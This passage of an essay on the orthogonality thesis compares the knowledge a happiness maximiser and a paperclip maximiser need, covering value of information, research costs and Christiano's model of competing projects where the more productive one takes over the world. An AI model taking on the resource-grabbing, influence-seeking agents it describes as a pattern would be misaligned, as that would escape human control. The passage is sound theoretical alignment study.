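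A more personal approach didn't help the human persuaders either. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the others. Matching coached debaters at their own pace is still a considerable achievement, but this kind of persuasion may require much less knowledge of a person's feelings than making them happy does.

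The effects also faded. At follow-up, typically ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A paperclip maximiser that needs votes for its factory may only have to change people's minds until the election, but a happiness maximiser also has to know what will still affect people years later.

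### When feelings are worth studying

An agent benefits from learning a fact only if the fact could change what it does. If U is the score the agent gives an outcome, a is an action and f is what it might learn, then the value of learning f is

E[maxₐ E(U | a, f)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The first term is the score the agent expects if it can learn f before acting, and the second is the score it expects if it has to act without knowing f.

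Suppose a happiness maximiser and a paperclip maximiser each run a factory with 1,000 workers and could play music there for free. The music won't affect production, and it is equally likely to raise or lower every worker's happiness by 1 point. Without more information, the happiness maximiser expects no gain from playing it. If it could find out the effect first, it would play the music only if that made the workers happier, so it would gain 1,000 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Finding out is therefore worth an average of 500 points to the happiness maximiser, but it wouldn't help the paperclip maximiser make more paperclips.

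If the music also made people less likely to quit, the paperclip maximiser would have reason to find this out, but it could do so by counting resignations and ignoring how anyone felt. Arbital points out that even an efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run and which questions to think about. Two equally able agents would therefore learn different things if their goals made different experiments worthwhile.

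An agent might still learn about feelings as a by-product, because feelings help to explain behaviour. A woman's mood may affect how well she sleeps, how much she spends, how she speaks to colleagues and whether she comes to work. A model that includes her mood could be simpler than one with a separate rule for each of these. A paperclip maximiser that learned efficiently might therefore discover something close to mood.

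A paperclip maximiser's estimate of people's moods would only have to be accurate enough to predict their behaviour. If people usually quit when their satisfaction at work falls below 3 out of 10, the paperclip maximiser has to know who is near 3. It has much less reason to distinguish a 6 from an 8, while a happiness maximiser might spend most of its budget on raising people from 6 to 8. The paperclip maximiser's estimate would also miss the unhappiness of a man who hates his job but can't afford to leave.

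*Orthogonality is expensive* explains that planning every step with a full world model takes a great deal of computing, so engineers often train an agent to choose actions that suit one particular reward. They can also specialise the world model, leaving out knowledge the agent doesn't need. The agent then takes less computing to run but is less able to pursue a different goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a world model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. Leaving out knowledge in this way is compatible with the theorem, which applies to agents that can already pursue many goals.

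### Leaving out knowledge of people

Designers would find it difficult to keep all knowledge of people out of an AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant consider how to build capable AI without models of human preferences or thinking. Their main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Because people will use the transport, even specifying the task without modelling them is hard. Abstract puzzles also contain some information about the people who wrote them. For some tasks, modelling people may be the best way to do well.

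An agent's initial knowledge of people depends partly on its training. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human writing and video. A paperclip maximiser built from a language model would start out knowing a lot of psychology, even if it had no use for it. A happiness maximiser built from the same model would start with the same knowledge, and would mainly need to improve on the model's weak predictions about individuals and long-term effects. If both agents were trained in a virtual world instead, they would have to learn about people from scratch. Once both knew enough to run a business, the happiness maximiser would still have far more to learn than the paperclip maximiser.

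The two kinds of knowledge may still be separable in principle. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an imagined AI that is extremely good with physical objects and technology but can't model minds in any detail. A paperclip maximiser that owned its mines, factories and power supply could also work without detailed models of minds, though it would perhaps need a rough model of anyone who might interfere. A happiness maximiser would need to understand people however much it owned.

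In the transport example, an agent whose only goal was to fill trains would need to know only where people travel and how long they will wait. An agent whose goal was to make passengers happy would also need to know whether they would get used to a shorter journey, and whether they would spend the time saved with friends or at work.

### The cost of knowing more

An agent has to discover a general fact, such as how long the benefits of friendship last, only once, and can then use it for everyone. The richer the agent is, the smaller the share of its budget this kind of research takes. If the extra research costs 10 billion dollars, it takes 10 per cent of a budget of 100 billion dollars, but only 0.001 per cent of a budget of 1,000 trillion dollars.

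The cost of learning about individuals grows in proportion to the population. Asking eight billion people about their lives every year, at 20 dollars each, would cost 160 billion dollars a year. But if the agent spent 20,000 dollars a year on each person's happiness, the questions would account for only 0.1 per cent of that. They would be worthwhile if they made the rest of the spending even slightly more effective.

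Money is less useful when the evidence takes time to arrive. Finding out how a new treatment for babies affects them at age 60 takes about 60 years, however many researchers the agent hires. The agent could use early signs instead, at the risk of relying on a poor proxy, or choose treatments that it can reverse.

A happiness maximiser could also postpone much of the research. It could first compete for resources as a paperclip maximiser would, by buying mines and building factories, and later spend its wealth on studying happiness. The delay would leave it at little disadvantage in the competition, but people alive in the meantime would miss the benefits of the research. It would also have to know enough about people to avoid causing them lasting misery while it grew.

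Besides having to pay for research, an agent that lacks knowledge uses its resources badly. If the best policy would raise happiness by 10 points per person and the agent chooses one that raises it by 6, it loses 40 per cent of the possible gain, however rich it is. A rival comparing the two agents' factories and bank balances would not see this loss. More money wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because experiments on a simulated brain may never settle whether the simulation feels anything.

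### Competing at a disadvantage

The extra work could also leave the happiness maximiser with fewer resources if it has to compete with agents that don't do it. In the comments on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how much such a disadvantage would matter. Yudkowsky suggested that an agent with human values could compete well if its technology was as good as anyone's and its thinking was 95 per cent as efficient. He thought this would be true even if AI improved slowly, which would give small differences more time to matter.

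Christiano replied with a simple model, which he posted on Arbital. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is a factor of 2, so a project has about a two-thirds chance of being between half and twice as productive as is typical for it. If one project has a disadvantage of d, its typical productivity is 1 − d times its rival's, and its chance of winning is

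Φ(ln(1 − d) / (√2 · ln 2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The √2 is there because both projects vary. For a 5 per cent disadvantage, z is −0.051 / 0.980, or about −0.052, which gives Christiano's estimate of 48 per cent.

| Typical productivity compared with the rival's | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

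A small disadvantage matters little in this model because luck has such a large effect. Christiano noted that it would matter more if productivity varied less, if there were more competitors, or if the contest lasted long enough for luck to average out. If the standard deviation of productivity were a factor of 1.1, a project with a 5 per cent disadvantage would win 35 per cent of the time. If we kept the original factor of 2 but averaged the logarithm of productivity over 100 independent rounds, it would win 30 per cent of the time.

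Christiano thought the actual loss might be "tenths of a percent", partly because projects with good values might be likely to win anyway and partly because the world might coordinate to avoid such a race. He called a 5 per cent loss of efficiency "regrettable but far from catastrophic". This was close to Yudkowsky's view, but Christiano was less sure that an agent with any given goal could be 95 per cent efficient. He thought 99 per cent confidence was much too high even for 50 per cent efficiency. He also thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that efficient agents couldn't have.

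One of several possible reasons he gave is that a powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which would tend to spread whether or not they served its goal. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence might be able to let them compete, while an agent with another goal would have to spend effort controlling them. Yudkowsky's answer about curiosity applies here too, since an agent that wanted happy people would also seek influence when this helped. But it would still have to spend effort controlling its own processes, as would a paperclip maximiser.

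Some useful algorithms might also work by optimising the agent's own sensory data. Redirecting them towards anything outside the agent could take a fixed share of its resources, however large the agent grew. Both maximisers would have to do this, since paperclips and happy people exist outside the agent. The happiness maximiser might need a larger share because it would have to connect the data to feelings that its sensors can't detect.

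Christiano's remaining reason applies more directly to a complicated goal. An agent may be unable to limit its use of the goal to high-level decisions and do all the detailed work without it. For example, a hospital designer can calculate the strength of a beam without thinking about happiness, but may need to consider happiness when choosing the size of a window. The more small decisions depend on the goal, the more often the agent has to consult it. A short instruction such as "find out what makes people happy" saves space, but it might still be longer than the description of a paperclip, and the agent would have to carry it out.

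Christiano worried more that people would greatly underestimate a loss of efficiency. They might believe that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is 0.0001 per cent as effective. In his model, the lower effectiveness would reduce that approach's chance of winning from 0.9 per cent to practically zero.

A happiness maximiser could suffer a loss that large if it tested every decision on people. If it waited 30 days to hear how people felt before making a decision that its rival could make in a second, it would make such decisions about 2.6 million times more slowly. It could avoid most of the delay by testing only policies likely to affect how people felt and using predictions for everything else. It would rarely have to stop when digging a mine but might often have to when designing a school.
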